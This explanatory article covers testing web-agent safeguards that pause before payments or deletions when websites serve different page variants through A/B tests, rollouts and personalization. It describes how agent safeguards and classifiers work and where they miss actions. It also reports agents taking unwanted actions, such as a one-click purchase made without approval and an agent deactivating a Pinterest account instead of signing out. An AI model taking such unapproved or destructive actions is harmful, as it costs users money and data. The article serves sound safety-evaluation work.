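# Testing AI agent safeguards when a website shows different pages to different visitors

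## Web agents, their safeguards and the problem of the missing single website

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits forms to carry out a user's task. Some of its actions, such as paying, sending, publishing, cancelling and deleting, are hard or impossible to undo. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are checks that should stop the agent or ask the user before such an action, and test them on websites. But at any moment a large website serves many variants of the same page to different visitors, and a safeguard that works on one variant may fail on another.

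Suppose two people ask the same agent to order coffee filters from the same shop, and to check with them before paying. The agent opens the same checkout address for both people at the same minute, but the shop shows it two different pages. On the first person's page, a "Continue" button leads to a review page with the total, the delivery address and a second button that places the order. On the second person's page, the button in the same spot reads "Get it Friday", and one click on it charges a saved card with no review page. When the agent clicks the button, it reaches the review page and stops to ask in the first case, but buys the filters without asking in the second.

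A developer who had tested the safeguard only on the first page would correctly have recorded a pass, but the second user would still have been charged without approving it.

### From page to action

Google's documentation for Computer Use, a tool for building web agents on its Gemini models, describes the basic cycle. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the browser. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click at a point on the screen, and newer models add a short statement of the action's purpose. The program carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The cycle repeats until the task ends. Some agents follow the same cycle but use the page's code or a text outline of its buttons and fields instead of a screenshot.

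Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, write one step of it as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid u, o_t, \tau_{<t})$$

Here the agent draws its next action $a_t$ from $\pi$, a distribution that depends on the user's task $u$, the page $o_t$ at step $t$, and the history $\tau_{<t}$ of earlier steps. If two people give the same agent the same task but the website shows them different pages, the agent has two different problems to solve. Because the action is drawn at random, the same page can also produce different actions on different runs, so a tester who sees two different results can't assume that different pages caused them.

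### Where the safeguard sits

The safeguard operates between the agent's choice of an action and its execution. In Google's tool, the response containing the proposed click may also include a safety decision that allows the action, requires the user's confirmation, or forbids the program to run it. The developer's program has to act on this decision. One of the built-in policy categories covers payments and retail checkout. No check on the agent's side can undo a click once it has reached the shop's server.

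Developers fill this gap in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, describes a safeguard inside the agent. OpenAI trains the model to be careful with consequential actions and gives it a written policy on when to pause for approval, for example before purchases. Parker's *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (2025) describes a second model in Google's Chrome browser, a "critic" that vetoes proposed actions that don't serve the user's goal. A fixed rule also requires the agent to get the user's permission before it opens any site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks. For purchases, Parker writes only that the agent "will try to pause". Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, a help page for the company's browser agent, describes a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) that checks every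 action before it runs and blocks it or holds it for approval if it looks risky.

These safeguards also differ in how much of the page they receive. Chrome's critic gets only a description of the proposed action, which keeps malicious text on the page away from it. The automated check in Anthropic's browser agent can use the latest screenshot.

This matters because an action alone may give very little indication of its consequence. In the coffee-filter example, both agents could propose the identical click, down to the coordinates. Yang and colleagues describe a related case in which a user asks for a purchase and the agent correctly clicks "Checkout", but the site has added a warranty to the basket unasked, so the click buys that too. They built a defence that sits between agent and site, looks for such conditions and undoes them before the click goes through. In tests on pages with one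 deceptive feature each, it cut the share of runs that ended in the deceptive outcome from 29.5% to 4.5%. They study the state of a page and do not compare visitors, but when pages differ between visitors, whoever judges the click also has to judge the page.

Software is doing more and more of that judging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an October update that makes an automated check the default, in place of action-by-action approval, in most of the company's Claude apps. The evidence behind the change comes from Claude Code, a programming agent. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and swapped one routine permission request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The 89% figure shouldn't be applied to shopping sites, but the study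 is a good reason to doubt that a person clicking "approve" would make up for a weak safeguard.

### Miss rate and false stop rate

A safeguard can make two kinds of error. Its miss rate is the share of high-consequence actions needing a stop that it lets through. Its false stop rate is the share of harmless actions that it interrupts.

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions in a test. Forty are payments or deletions that the safeguard should stop, and the other 960 are harmless. The safeguard stops 38 of the 40, so its miss rate is 2/40, or 5%. It also interrupts 24 of the 960, a false stop rate of 2.5%. Now suppose that eight of the 40 were proposed on a page like the second coffee-filter page, and that both misses were among those eight. The miss rate is then 25% on that variant and zero everywhere else, so the overall 5% is correct but doesn't match the rate on either.

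Lowering one of the two rates tends to raise the other, and in the checkout example the result depends on which variant of the page the agent sees. A safeguard that stops at every button on a checkout page would catch the one-click purchase but would also interrupt the harmless "Continue" for no reason. One that stops only at the words "Place order" would let "Continue" through but miss the one-click purchase.

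Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates, as false negatives and false positives, for an earlier version of its programming safeguard. A fast first filter missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and interrupted 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which rechecks whatever the first stage flags, cut the interruptions to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. The 0.4% is based on 10,000 actions, but the 17% is based on only 52, or about nine misses, which gives a standard 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use, so the miss rate, which is the more important of the two, is usually measured on fewer examples.

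The published figures for agents that use a browser mostly measure how often the agent fails to stop when it should, and not how often it stops needlessly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives "confirmation recall", the share of relevant actions before which the agent correctly asked the user (one minus the miss rate). It was 91.0% overall, which OpenAI thought was an underestimate, and 100% for financial transactions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports 1.00 for financial transactions and 0.94 for confirmations in general. Zheng, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *WebGuard* that even 95% recall lets one risky action in twenty through. Neither of OpenAI's tables gives a false stop rate, which makes a perfect score hard to interpret, because an agent that asked before every click would also get 1.00. The tables also break results down by type of action but not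 by type of page, so a reader can't tell how many kinds of checkout page the 1.00 covers.

The newer OpenAI card for GPT-6 Astra reports how often runs ended in an unauthorized transaction. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, the rate was 6.8% without the written confirmation policy and 4.3% with it. These figures are useful, but they are not miss rates, because they combine how often the agent set out to do something unwanted with how often it failed to ask first.

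False stops reduce safety when the agent stops to ask a person a question. In Anthropic's study, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. People seem to answer less carefully after each needless question. False stops can also prevent an agent from finishing its work. One defence that Yang and colleagues ran on a set of deceptive shopping pages reduced deceptive outcomes from 37.5% to 9.5%, but completed tasks fell from 47.6% to 10.2%.

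### What a page request reveals

A browser loads a page by sending a request to the site's server. The request includes information besides the page's address, and scripts on the page can collect more once it loads. The site can use any of this information to choose which variant of the page to show.

| What the site receives | What its operator can infer | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Cookie (a small piece of data the site stored earlier) | Whether this browser has visited before, and which version it got then | Experiments and rollouts |
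| Login | The account, with its order history, saved cards and membership | Accounts and devices |
| Network address | Approximate country, and whether the connection comes from a home or a data centre | Location; automated visitors |
| Browser details | Phone or computer, screen size, browser version, traces of automation software | Accounts and devices; automated visitors |
| Language setting | The languages the visitor prefers | Location |

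The page a visitor sees can depend on experiments and rollouts, accounts and devices, location, and whether the site thinks the visitor is a machine. In an A/B test, a site randomly splits visitors between variants and compares their behaviour. In a staged rollout, it releases a change to a growing share of visitors, say 1%, then 10%, then everyone. Chance largely determines which version a visitor gets, and a cookie or an account number then keeps the visitor in the same group. Busy sites run many experiments at once, and on the search engine Bing the possible combinations run into the billions. Differences due to accounts and devices aren't random. A returning customer with a saved card may get a shorter checkout than a stranger, and a phone may get a different layout from a laptop. Pages also vary by location because currency, language and law differ from place to place. A site that takes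 a visitor for a machine may respond with a puzzle, a reduced page or a refusal.

The fourth source affects web agents directly, because they are machines. How easily a site can detect this depends partly on where the agent's browser runs. According to Parker, Chrome's agent works inside the user's own browser, where the user may already be logged in to the sites it visits. OpenAI says the 2025 ChatGPT agent used a remote browser. Agents might also identify themselves. *Mind the Web* (2025) proposes a standard label for agent traffic, similar to the line browsers send to give their name and version, so that sites could ask agents for extra verification. A site that adopted this would have another reason to serve agents a different page.

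Testing adds a further mismatch. A test harness, the software that runs an agent through test tasks and records the results, needs its own browser. Google's sample code opens a new browser session, with no cookies or login, in a window of 1440 by 900 pixels. To a shop, this harness looks like a first-time visitor on a desktop computer, quite possibly connecting from a data centre. The customer whose saved card is at stake fits none of that description. The harness would therefore never reach the one-click checkout in the coffee-filter example, which requires a saved card, however many times it ran.

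### One pass, many variants

A website can change over time, and it can also show different pages to different visitors at the same moment. A developer can catch changes over time by repeating an old test, but this does not check the pages that other visitors are getting today.

*Online Mind2Web* (Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 136 live sites. In a live test, the agent sees a page that the site serves to visitors, but the tester seldom chooses the variant and may not know which one the agent saw. Testing on a fixed copy keeps the page the same every time, but that page is at best one variant as it stood on the day it was copied.

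With either method, the tester has results from one variant or a handful, while users see many more. Whether a pass on one variant applies to the others depends on how the variants differ and whether the safeguard's decision relies on any of those differences. In the coffee-filter case, the pass was almost no evidence about the other variant, because the safeguard acted on a review page that the second user was never shown. If the two variants had differed only in the colour of the button, the pass would probably have held for both.

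## How A/B tests, feature flags and staged rollouts assign visitors to variants

A site can keep a visitor in the same group of an A/B test by calculating the variant from a cookie or account number instead of choosing one at random on each visit. Safeguard testers need to know how this calculation works because it determines whether another test run will reach a new variant or repeat the old one.

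### From identifier to bucket

Suppose the coffee-filter shop is running an experiment called "fast-checkout" on customers who have a saved card. The shop shows 40% of them the old checkout with its review page and 60% the one-click button. A customer with account number 48213 opens the checkout.

The shop's software first checks that the customer is eligible, which here means logged in and with a saved card. It then joins the experiment's name to the account number, which gives the text "fast-checkout_48213". It puts this text through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a number with no visible pattern. Say that the result is 2,914,806,278. The software divides this by 10,000 and keeps the remainder $n$, which is 6,278:

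$$n = h(\text{experiment name},\ \text{visitor ID}) \bmod 10{,}000$$

The remainder is always between 0 and 9,999. The shop assigns remainders from 0 to 3,999 to the old checkout and 4,000 to 9,999 to the new one-click checkout. This customer's remainder is in the second range, so they see the one-click checkout.

Companies that sell experimentation software describe nearly the same steps. The 40/60 split and the number 6,278 come from a worked example in VWO's *How User Bucketing Works*. Zoho's *Bucketting and MurmurHash in Variation Assignment* describes the joined text and the division by 10,000. Optimizely also uses a scale of 10,000, which lets a site adjust its traffic in steps of 0.01%. Amplitude uses the hash twice, once to determine whether a visitor gets any variant and once to determine which.

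A hash function always returns the same number for the same text, so customer 48213 will get the one-click button again tomorrow, and also on a phone if the customer logs in there. Optimizely's *User Context and Bucketing* explains that the server therefore doesn't have to store a record for each visitor.

### When a visitor gets a new variant

A site can assign variants to visitors who have no account by hashing a number that it stored in a cookie. If visitors clear their cookies, the site gives them a new number and assigns a variant again. Microsoft's *Patterns of Trustworthy Experimentation* warns that they may then land in the other variant on their next visit.

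Some sites assign variants to units larger or smaller than a person. Microsoft sometimes assigns a whole company to one variant, because the company's administrators may want every employee to have the same product. Optimizely lets a site give several users one shared identifier, which puts them all in the same bucket, according to Optimizely's *Assign variations with bucketing ids*. Most experiments on Khanmigo, an AI tutor for schools, assign each conversation separately, so one student can get version A in one conversation and version B in the next, according to *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026).

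| What the site hashes | What gives a tester a new draw | What gives the same variant again |
|---|---|---|
| A cookie | Clearing the cookie, or a new browser profile | Repeating the test in the same profile |
| An account number | A different account | Clearing cookies and logging back in |
| An identifier that a company or group shares | An account outside the group | A colleague's account |
| One conversation or visit | Starting another one | Reloading the page within the same one |

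A visitor can also switch variants when the site edits the experiment. If the shop changes its split from 40/60 to 30/70, customers numbered 3,000 to 3,999 switch from the review page to one-click purchase. Optimizely's *How bucketing works* gives an example with three visitors. With 40% of traffic in the experiment, only the first visitor takes part and sees variant A. At 65%, the second visitor joins and sees B. The site then raises traffic to 100% and changes the split from 50/50 to 60/40, which moves the second visitor from B to A and puts the third in B.

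Raising the total traffic alone would not have moved anyone already in the experiment to a different variant. A site can change the split without moving people by saving each assignment and looking it up before calculating a new one.

### Feature flags, rollouts and holdouts

A feature flag is a switch in a site's software that turns a feature on or off for chosen visitors without a new release. A staged rollout can choose those visitors using the same numbering as an A/B test. At 1%, the shop turns the feature on for visitors numbered 0 to 99, at 5% for those up to 499, and at 10% for those up to 999. Visitors who already have the feature keep it as the percentage rises. A customer whose number for this feature is 6,278 would get it only when the rollout reached about 63%.

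Microsoft describes releasing a change to 1% of users, then 5%, then 10%. Before that, it may release the change to its own employees or to beta testers, who have agreed to try unfinished features. An outside tester cannot get a version that only employees receive. Even at the 1% stage, a tester who opened twenty new browser profiles would miss the feature on all twenty about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$).

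Some sites keep a group of visitors, called a holdout, on the old version after a rollout has officially finished, to measure the effects of new features over a longer period. *A/B Testing at Scale*, Dmitriev's 2016 talk about Microsoft's experiments, reports that 10% of Bing's eligible users were in a holdout and that Microsoft changed its members once a year.

Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, gathered accounts of current practice at a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Some platforms still run dedicated long-term holdouts, mostly for their most important changes, because maintaining an old version is expensive. Facebook, for example, gave a random group of users a version of its feed with fewer quality rules and was still measuring the effect two years later.

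If a shop adds a review page to prevent accidental purchases but withholds the change from a tenth of its customers (a holdout), those customers can still buy with one click, so a safeguard that relies on the review page may not work for them.

In some experiments, the software also moves traffic from variants that are doing badly to better ones while the experiment runs, as *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) describes. Visitors who already have a variant may keep it, as they do with Stats Accelerator, Optimizely's version of this feature.

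This makes new profiles a poor guide to what existing users see. Suppose that half of a shop's customers enter an experiment while the split is 50/50, and the other half enter after the losing variant's share has been cut to 10%. If everyone keeps their first assignment, 30% of customers have the losing variant, but a tester who opens a new profile after the cut has only a 10% chance of getting it.

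### How separate experiments combine

The shop probably has other experiments running at the same time. The software includes the experiment's name in the text it hashes, so customer 48213 gets an unrelated number in each one. "Button-colour_48213" might give 1,904 and put the customer in that experiment's control group, which sees the existing design. Whether a customer has the one-click checkout therefore doesn't help predict which button colour they have, and every combination of the two can occur.

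When several experiments run on the same page, the number of possible combinations is the product of the number of variants in each. *Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) describes two experiments on a LinkedIn page that led to a paid subscription. One tested five versions of the page's content and the other tested three layouts, making 15 combinations. Of the people who encountered at least one of these experiments, 58.5% encountered both. Most of the rest saw the layout test but didn't scroll or click far enough to reach the content test.

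In that case, the effect of one new layout depended on the content shown with it. The layout raised a measure of conversion by 26.2% when LinkedIn averaged over all the content versions, but by 48.6% with the original content. This is evidence about customers rather than AI agents, and Hosseini cites research that found most such interactions to be small. It still shows why a tester can't always check two changes separately and assume they will behave the same way together.

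Running many experiments at once can create billions of possible versions of a site. In 2013, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues reported in *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* that Bing was running over 200 experiments at once and that most users were in about 15 of them. With five variants in each, this made $5^{15}$, or about 30 billion, possible versions of Bing. By Dmitriev's talk three years later, Bing had 300 to 500 experiments running and each user was in more than 30. Dmitriev gave a lower total of just over one billion ($2^{30}$) because that calculation used two variants per experiment instead of five.

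Both totals count possible combinations, not pages that someone had looked at. Because 30 billion is several times the number of people on Earth, most of those versions of Bing had no visitor. Many would also have been almost impossible to tell apart. *Statistical Challenges in Online Controlled Experiments* (Larsen, Stallrich and colleagues, 2023) mentions Google's test of 41 shades of blue, which alone multiplies the number of versions by 41. It also mentions an Amazon experiment that moved credit card offers from the homepage to the checkout page, where an agent could encounter them just before paying.

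For this reason, a safeguard tester can ignore most of the total. If only three of a user's 15 experiments affect the pages between the basket and the payment, and each has five variants, there are 125 possible checkouts. With two variants each, there are eight. Sites also rule out some combinations. Khanmigo's developers, for instance, run conflicting experiments on separate slices of traffic, so no conversation is in more than one of them.

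More recent figures are larger, but most count experiments across a whole company. Sigerson and colleagues report that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year. Microsoft runs about 100,000 and Meta hundreds of thousands. Lees and Martin Montull (2025), two Meta engineers, say thousands run at once in the company's advertising systems alone.

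*Democratizing online controlled experiments at Booking.com* (2017) reports that the travel site runs more than a thousand experiments at any one time. *Jorden Lentze*, a Boussias Events conference page for a talk by a Booking.com employee, still gives over 1,000 after 20 years of testing. Sigerson and colleagues cite a yearly total of more than 25,000. Together, these figures imply that an average experiment lasts roughly two weeks. If Microsoft's experiments last as long, it has about 3,800 running at once across all its products. It is harder to find out how many experiments a given user is in, though Larsen and colleagues write that it can be hundreds at the largest companies.

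### Twin profiles and Expedia's three buckets

Visitors normally can't see how a site assigns them to variants. When two browser profiles get different pages, a tester might attribute the difference to the browser or the login when the site had assigned the profiles to different variants.

Hannak, Soeller and colleagues (2014) found a good way to deal with this problem in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites*. They studied which features of a visitor changed the search results and prices on 16 American shopping and travel sites. To test operating systems, for example, they ran one automated profile for each system, plus a second profile identical to one of them. Each day, all the profiles sent the same 20 searches to a site. They sent each search at the same moment, from neighbouring internet addresses in Boston to the same server addresses.

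Because a profile and its twin had the same settings, any difference between their results had to be noise. The researchers attributed a difference to the operating system only if it was larger than the difference between the twins.

On the travel site Expedia, the twin profiles never received matching hotel results. A profile that presented itself as a Windows 7 computer shared only about 40% of its hotels with its twin, but it matched an Internet Explorer profile from a different part of the study. Such matches held day after day. The researchers suspected that Expedia was running an A/B test that assigned visitors by cookie, and that the profiles had fallen into three buckets.

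One of their profiles cleared its cookies after every search, so it could test whether the assignment depended on the cookie. If so, Expedia should have assigned the profile to a bucket again after each clearing, and it did. Of the profile's results, 62% matched the first bucket, 21% the second and 9% the third, while 7% matched none. Expedia's staff later confirmed that the company ran extensive A/B tests. Without the twins, the researchers could easily have mistaken the differences between buckets for an effect of the operating system.

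Results in the first two of the three buckets overlapped by about 90%, so a tester who had seen one had seen most of the other. Visitors in the third bucket, the rarest, saw results that were more than 60% different, so a tester would most have wanted to find that one.

The profiles that kept their cookies stayed in the same buckets for about three weeks, until Expedia moved them to different ones on 21 April. The researchers couldn't determine why. On some days, such as those between 12 and 15 April, the profile that cleared its cookies never landed in the third bucket.

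The percentages describe only Expedia in the spring of 2014 and don't show what the site does now. But vendors still describe the same method of assignment, and the twin is still an easy and useful control. A tester who wants to know whether a safeguard behaves differently on a phone and a laptop should also run two identical laptops.

### What a test harness draws

A test harness can reuse one browser profile for all its runs or open a new one each time. If it reuses a profile and the site assigns variants by cookie, a hundred runs will all get the same variant. Those runs help measure how often the agent makes a mistake on that page, since the agent's choices vary from run to run, but they cover only one of the site's variants.

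With new profiles, each run is a new draw, but rare variants are still easy to miss. If a bucket receives 9% of new visitors, as Expedia's third one did, the chance that twenty new profiles all miss it is

$$0.91^{20} \approx 0.15$$

or about 15%. This assumes that the 9% holds steady while the test runs. In reality a site can stop sending new visitors to a bucket for a few days, and then no number of new profiles will reach it, even though people who were already in it may still be getting that variant.

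New profiles can also reach only the variants that the site gives to new visitors. Testing with many more new profiles would make the tester more confident about the checkouts those visitors see, but it would provide no information about the one-click button, which needs a saved card.

Opening new profiles also causes a problem when a developer compares two versions of a safeguard, because the site may show each version a different page. An apparent improvement could then come entirely from an easier checkout page. The developer can avoid this by saving a profile after the site assigns it a variant and running both versions from copies of that profile, provided that the site doesn't change the experiment between runs.

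### What sites change in their experiments

Companies rarely publish lists of their experiments, but the web product of one vendor, Optimizely, happened to reveal them. The code it sent to every visitor's browser contained the site's experiments, their variants and the groups of visitors each experiment was for. *A Peek at A/B Testing in the Wild* describes how Reisman and colleagues at Princeton used this code to study experiments across the web. In January 2016, they crawled 100,000 popular sites and found 3,306 that used Optimizely. These sites had about 51,471 experiments in total, with an average of 2.4 variants per experiment.

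Some experiments changed parts of a page that a safeguard might depend on. A company that sold fitness trackers tested a button that read either "learn more" or "buy now", but only on visitors from six internet addresses labelled as belonging to people who spent more than $1,000. A tester at any other address would not have seen either version. Two non-profits, charity: water and the Human Rights Campaign, ran experiments that changed the default amount in the donation box. An agent that left the default unchanged would have given a different sum depending on the variant it was assigned.

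The total of 51,471 is a rough guide at best. It includes bug fixes, such as a repair to a sign-in link on an empty shopping basket, because some developers found Optimizely a convenient way to edit their sites. The crawler visited only homepages, so the total misses experiments deeper in a site, where most payments and deletions happen. It can also miss variants that a site chooses on its own server before sending the page, because the visitor's browser need not receive a list of the alternatives.

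Experiments can also produce pages that nobody planned. Microsoft describes a test on its news site that was meant to make a small change. A configuration error removed the search box for everyone in the experiment, including the control group. Because both groups were affected equally, Microsoft noticed the error only when it compared them with users outside the experiment. A safeguard tester working from the company's list of intended variants would have missed that page.

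### Whether bots get the same variants

Automated visitors are a serious problem for A/B tests because they don't behave like customers. Dmitriev said in a talk that they made up over half of Bing's traffic. Makris, writing for the experiment company Statsig, reports that bots made up anywhere from none to half of the recorded visits to its customers' experiments. Experiment software therefore filters bots out, but products do this at different points, and only some methods affect the page a bot receives.

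Optimizely's web product assigns known bots to variants just as it does people. Optimizely's *Filter bot and spider traffic from results* explains that the product then leaves the bots' activity out of the results. VWO's *Preventing Bot Traffic from Impacting Your Experiments* also describes removing known bots from reports, and advises sites to block suspicious traffic before it reaches the experiment. By contrast, Croct, a smaller vendor, shows known bots the default content instead of an experimental variant unless the site turns this setting off, according to its *Bot exclusion*.

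Sites have a reason to treat at least some bots like ordinary visitors, because Google can demote or remove sites that show its crawler, Googlebot, different pages from the ones people get. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Needs A/B Testing Guidelines* reports that Google's John Mueller has said it's fine if the crawler always falls into one bucket. This can easily happen, because Googlebot generally doesn't accept cookies and so gets whatever version the site gives to browsers without them. A harness that blocks cookies could get stuck on one version in the same way, whereas the Northeastern profile that accepted cookies and then cleared them kept moving between buckets.

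All three vendors recognise known bots mainly by the user-agent string, which gives a browser's name and version. A web agent running in ordinary Chrome sends Chrome's usual string, so the vendors' bot lists won't catch it, and it will enter experiments like any other visitor. A test harness that identifies itself as automated could be on those lists. On a site using Croct's standard settings, a listed harness could open twenty new profiles and get the default page every time, while the agent's actual users still got the experimental variants.

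## How accounts, browsing history and devices change the page

The one-click button in the coffee-filter example depends on whether the visitor has a saved card, not on chance. This is personalization, which means a site chooses page content based on what it knows about the visitor, such as their login, past orders or device. To see a personalized page, a tester needs a profile with the login, history or device that triggers it.

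### What a login adds to a click

Logging in can change how a page looks, how many steps come before a commitment, and what the same click does. An agent can see a change in appearance, but it may discover a missing step only after clicking, and the page may not show at all that a click now has a different effect.

| What the account holds | Look of the page | Steps before commitment | Consequence of the same click |
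|---|---|---|---|
| Saved card and address | The card's last digits replace an empty form | Fewer | Charges that card and ships to that address |
| One-step purchase | An extra or relabelled button | Often just one | Places the order instead of opening a review page |
| Default subscription | A preselected option, sometimes in small print | Usually the same | Repeated charges instead of one |
| Stored consent | A missing dialog or tick-box | Fewer | Goes ahead on a permission the user gave earlier |
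| Administrator rights | Sometimes extra menus | Usually the same | Can affect other people's files or accounts |
| Account tier | Sometimes a badge or member price | Usually the same | A different price, fee or chance of undoing the action |

A saved card removes a barrier to payment that is separate from the agent's safeguard. If the shop has no card on file and the user hasn't given the agent one, the agent can't pay even if the safeguard fails. A test on such an account could end at the empty card form and appear to show that the safeguard worked.

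If a user once ticked "don't ask me again" while deleting photos, and has long forgotten it, they will get no warning when an agent deletes the next one. The effect of administrator rights can be even harder to notice. Suppose an employee asks an agent to remove a shared folder from a list. The "Remove" button might only hide the folder from an ordinary employee's own list, but delete it for the whole company if the employee is an administrator. Screenshots of the two pages could be identical. Similarly, a storage service might keep deleted files for 30 days on a paid plan but erase them immediately on a free one.

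A subscription that starts by default can charge a user long after they click to sign up. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* describes a US Federal Trade Commission case alleging that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, did not tell people who signed up for a free trial that it would automatically enrol them in its subscription, Instacart+. In December 2025, Instacart agreed to refund $60 million to customers it had charged without their express informed consent. A safeguard that checks only for a payment on the current page could easily let an agent start such a trial.

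### Member prices, click histories and phones

Hannak and colleagues tested which features of a visitor changed the results on 16 shopping and travel sites. They varied the browser, operating system, login, click history and purchase history one at a time. Most of these tests found no effect. Of the ten general retailers, only Home Depot showed different results for any of these features, and none of the car rental searches did.

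Logging in changed what visitors saw on Cheaptickets and Orbitz, two travel sites owned by the same company. On Cheaptickets, members got different prices, labelled "Members Only", on about 5% of hotels. These prices were $12 lower on average. Members also saw a slightly different set of hotels, with about two new ones on a page of 25. In some searches, including those for Bangkok and Montreal, up to 11 were new.

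To test the effect of account history, the researchers logged in to several accounts on each travel site every night for a week. One account always clicked the most expensive result and another the cheapest. Two more made reservations, one for expensive options and the other for cheap ones, and two control accounts neither clicked nor reserved anything. On Priceline, the accounts that had clicked or booked cheap hotels got slightly different hotels in a very different order. The new order didn't favour cheaper or more expensive hotels, and the prices didn't change. The researchers could not run the purchase test on general retailers, because they would have had to buy goods and return them.

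Two sites changed their pages depending on the visitor's device. Travelocity lowered the price of some hotels by about $15 for visitors using Safari on an iPhone or iPad, without labeling the discount. The study puts the share of hotels affected at about 5%, but also at 5 out of 50 on a page, which would be 10%. Home Depot's search results on phones and computers had almost no products in common on most days, and the phone results included more expensive products overall. Android users also saw different prices on about 6% of products, with an average difference of 41 cents.

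These results also date from 2014. The researchers looked only at search results and listed prices, so they didn't measure whether a login shortened the checkout. But the order of results can determine what an agent buys. If a user asks for "the first suitable hotel under $150", the agent could book a different hotel on the user's laptop than on their phone. Home Depot also sent computers, iPhones and Android phones pages with different underlying code, so an agent that reads code instead of screenshots would have had to interpret three different pages.

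### Instacart's price tests

The economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative produced *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) with Consumer Reports and the journalism non-profit More Perfect Union. In September 2025, the three groups asked volunteers to log in to Instacart at the same time, choose the same store and put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets. The volunteers sent in screenshots of the prices and stopped before paying. Of the 437 people who took part in the five tests, 193 sent in complete and correct results.

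About 74% of the products had more than one price. For those products, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. Differences between whole baskets were smaller, at about 7% on average, because a shopper with a high price for one product could have a low price for another. At a Safeway in Seattle, the same basket cost $114.34, $119.85 or $123.93, and only 8% of the shoppers got the lowest total.

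The report found no evidence that Instacart set these prices using what it knew about each customer. Age, race, gender, income and previous use of Instacart did not explain who paid more. The tests could have missed a small effect, since there were only about 39 usable results per store and the researchers didn't collect shopping histories for the Safeway tests. Instacart said that it assigned customers to prices at random, without using personal data, though brands that advertised through it might use data on shoppers' behaviour to choose discounts. If that's right, most of the differences came from an A/B test on logged-in customers and not from personalization.

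Instacart announced on 22 December 2025 that it was ending retailers' price tests immediately. It told Consumer Reports that retailers and food brands could still test promotions and discounts. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked the company for information about its pricing, citing a state law that requires businesses to disclose when they use personal data to set prices.

It is also still unclear whether other companies personalize prices. On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Target, Walmart and Uber, to explain how they set prices. The agency wants to know whether prices vary between people because of loyalty programmes or personal data (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*). The orders are part of a market study, not a finding that anyone broke the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC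 probing over "personalized pricing"*). Each company has 45 days to reply after receiving its order, so the answers are due around mid-December.

### Why a spending limit stops one shopper and not another

Suppose that three people ask an agent to buy the Seattle basket and to check with them first if it costs more than $120. The agent would buy the groceries without asking for the shoppers whose totals were $114.34 and $119.85, but would stop for the one whose total was $123.93. The safeguard would have worked correctly all three times. It compares the limit with the price on the page, and the shoppers had different prices. (These totals leave out taxes and service fees, which could push the $119.85 basket over the limit as well.)

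This can mislead a tester in two ways. If the test account happens to get the lowest price, the agent never needs to stop, so the tester can't learn whether it would. If two accounts get different prices, the tester may think the safeguard is inconsistent when only the totals differ. The tester can avoid both problems by reading the total before choosing the limits. With a total of $114.34, for example, the agent should buy under a limit of $118 and stop under a limit of $110.

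Discount rules have a similar problem even when everyone pays the same price. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., Groundwork Collaborative found that all shoppers could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. An agent told to buy only at a discount of at least 10% would have bought the ketchup for a shopper who saw $5.59 (10.7% off) but not for one who saw $5.29 (5.7% off).

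### What new and empty accounts leave out

Developers can't easily test on real customers' accounts, because a mistake could spend someone's money or delete their files. They can create test accounts instead, but these are usually new and almost empty. *WebSP-Eval* (Ramesh, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 28 live websites, using settings such as email notifications, cookies and profile visibility. The researchers made up account details such as names, ages and interests, and when a task needed something to work on, such as a code repository, they created an empty one.

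Mistakes look less serious on an empty account than they would on a real user's. In one run, an agent using Gemini 2.5 Flash was supposed to sign out of Pinterest but deactivated the account instead. A tester would lose little more than the time needed to set up the account again, but a real user could have lost access to years of saved pictures. An empty account can also change the steps in a task. A site might show a "Delete 3,000 files?" prompt before removing a full folder but remove an empty one immediately, so the tester would never see the confirmation that real users get.

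In the Northeastern study, artificial profiles missed much of the personalization that real users saw. Hannak and colleagues also paid 300 people to run the searches in their own browsers, with their existing cookies. The researchers sent all of this traffic through Boston, so location could not explain the results. The real users got personalized results on four of the ten general retailers, while the artificial profiles got them on only one. The researchers could not determine what caused the differences on Newegg and Sears. In one case, a real user saw a hotel for $633 while two simultaneous searches without cookies showed it for $565.

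Using older accounts would help, but each test run can change the account. An agent may leave products in the basket, save an address or accept an offer to skip a warning in future, so the next run starts from a different page.

Suppose the coffee-filter shop shows a review page for a customer's first order and offers one-click purchase after that. A safeguard always stops at the review page and always misses the one-click button. If the tester refuses permission every time the agent asks, the account never completes an order, so all twenty runs reach the review page and the safeguard passes each one. If the tester gives permission on the first run, the account becomes a returning customer's, and the safeguard misses the next nineteen purchases. The measured miss rate is therefore 0% or 95%, depending only on the tester's first answer.

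### Resetting an account between runs

Restoring a saved browser profile brings back its cookies, but it doesn't undo changes to the account. The site stores orders, settings and permissions on its own servers, so changes to them carry over to the next run. Creating a new account for every run would solve this, but Ramesh and colleagues judged that too much work at scale.

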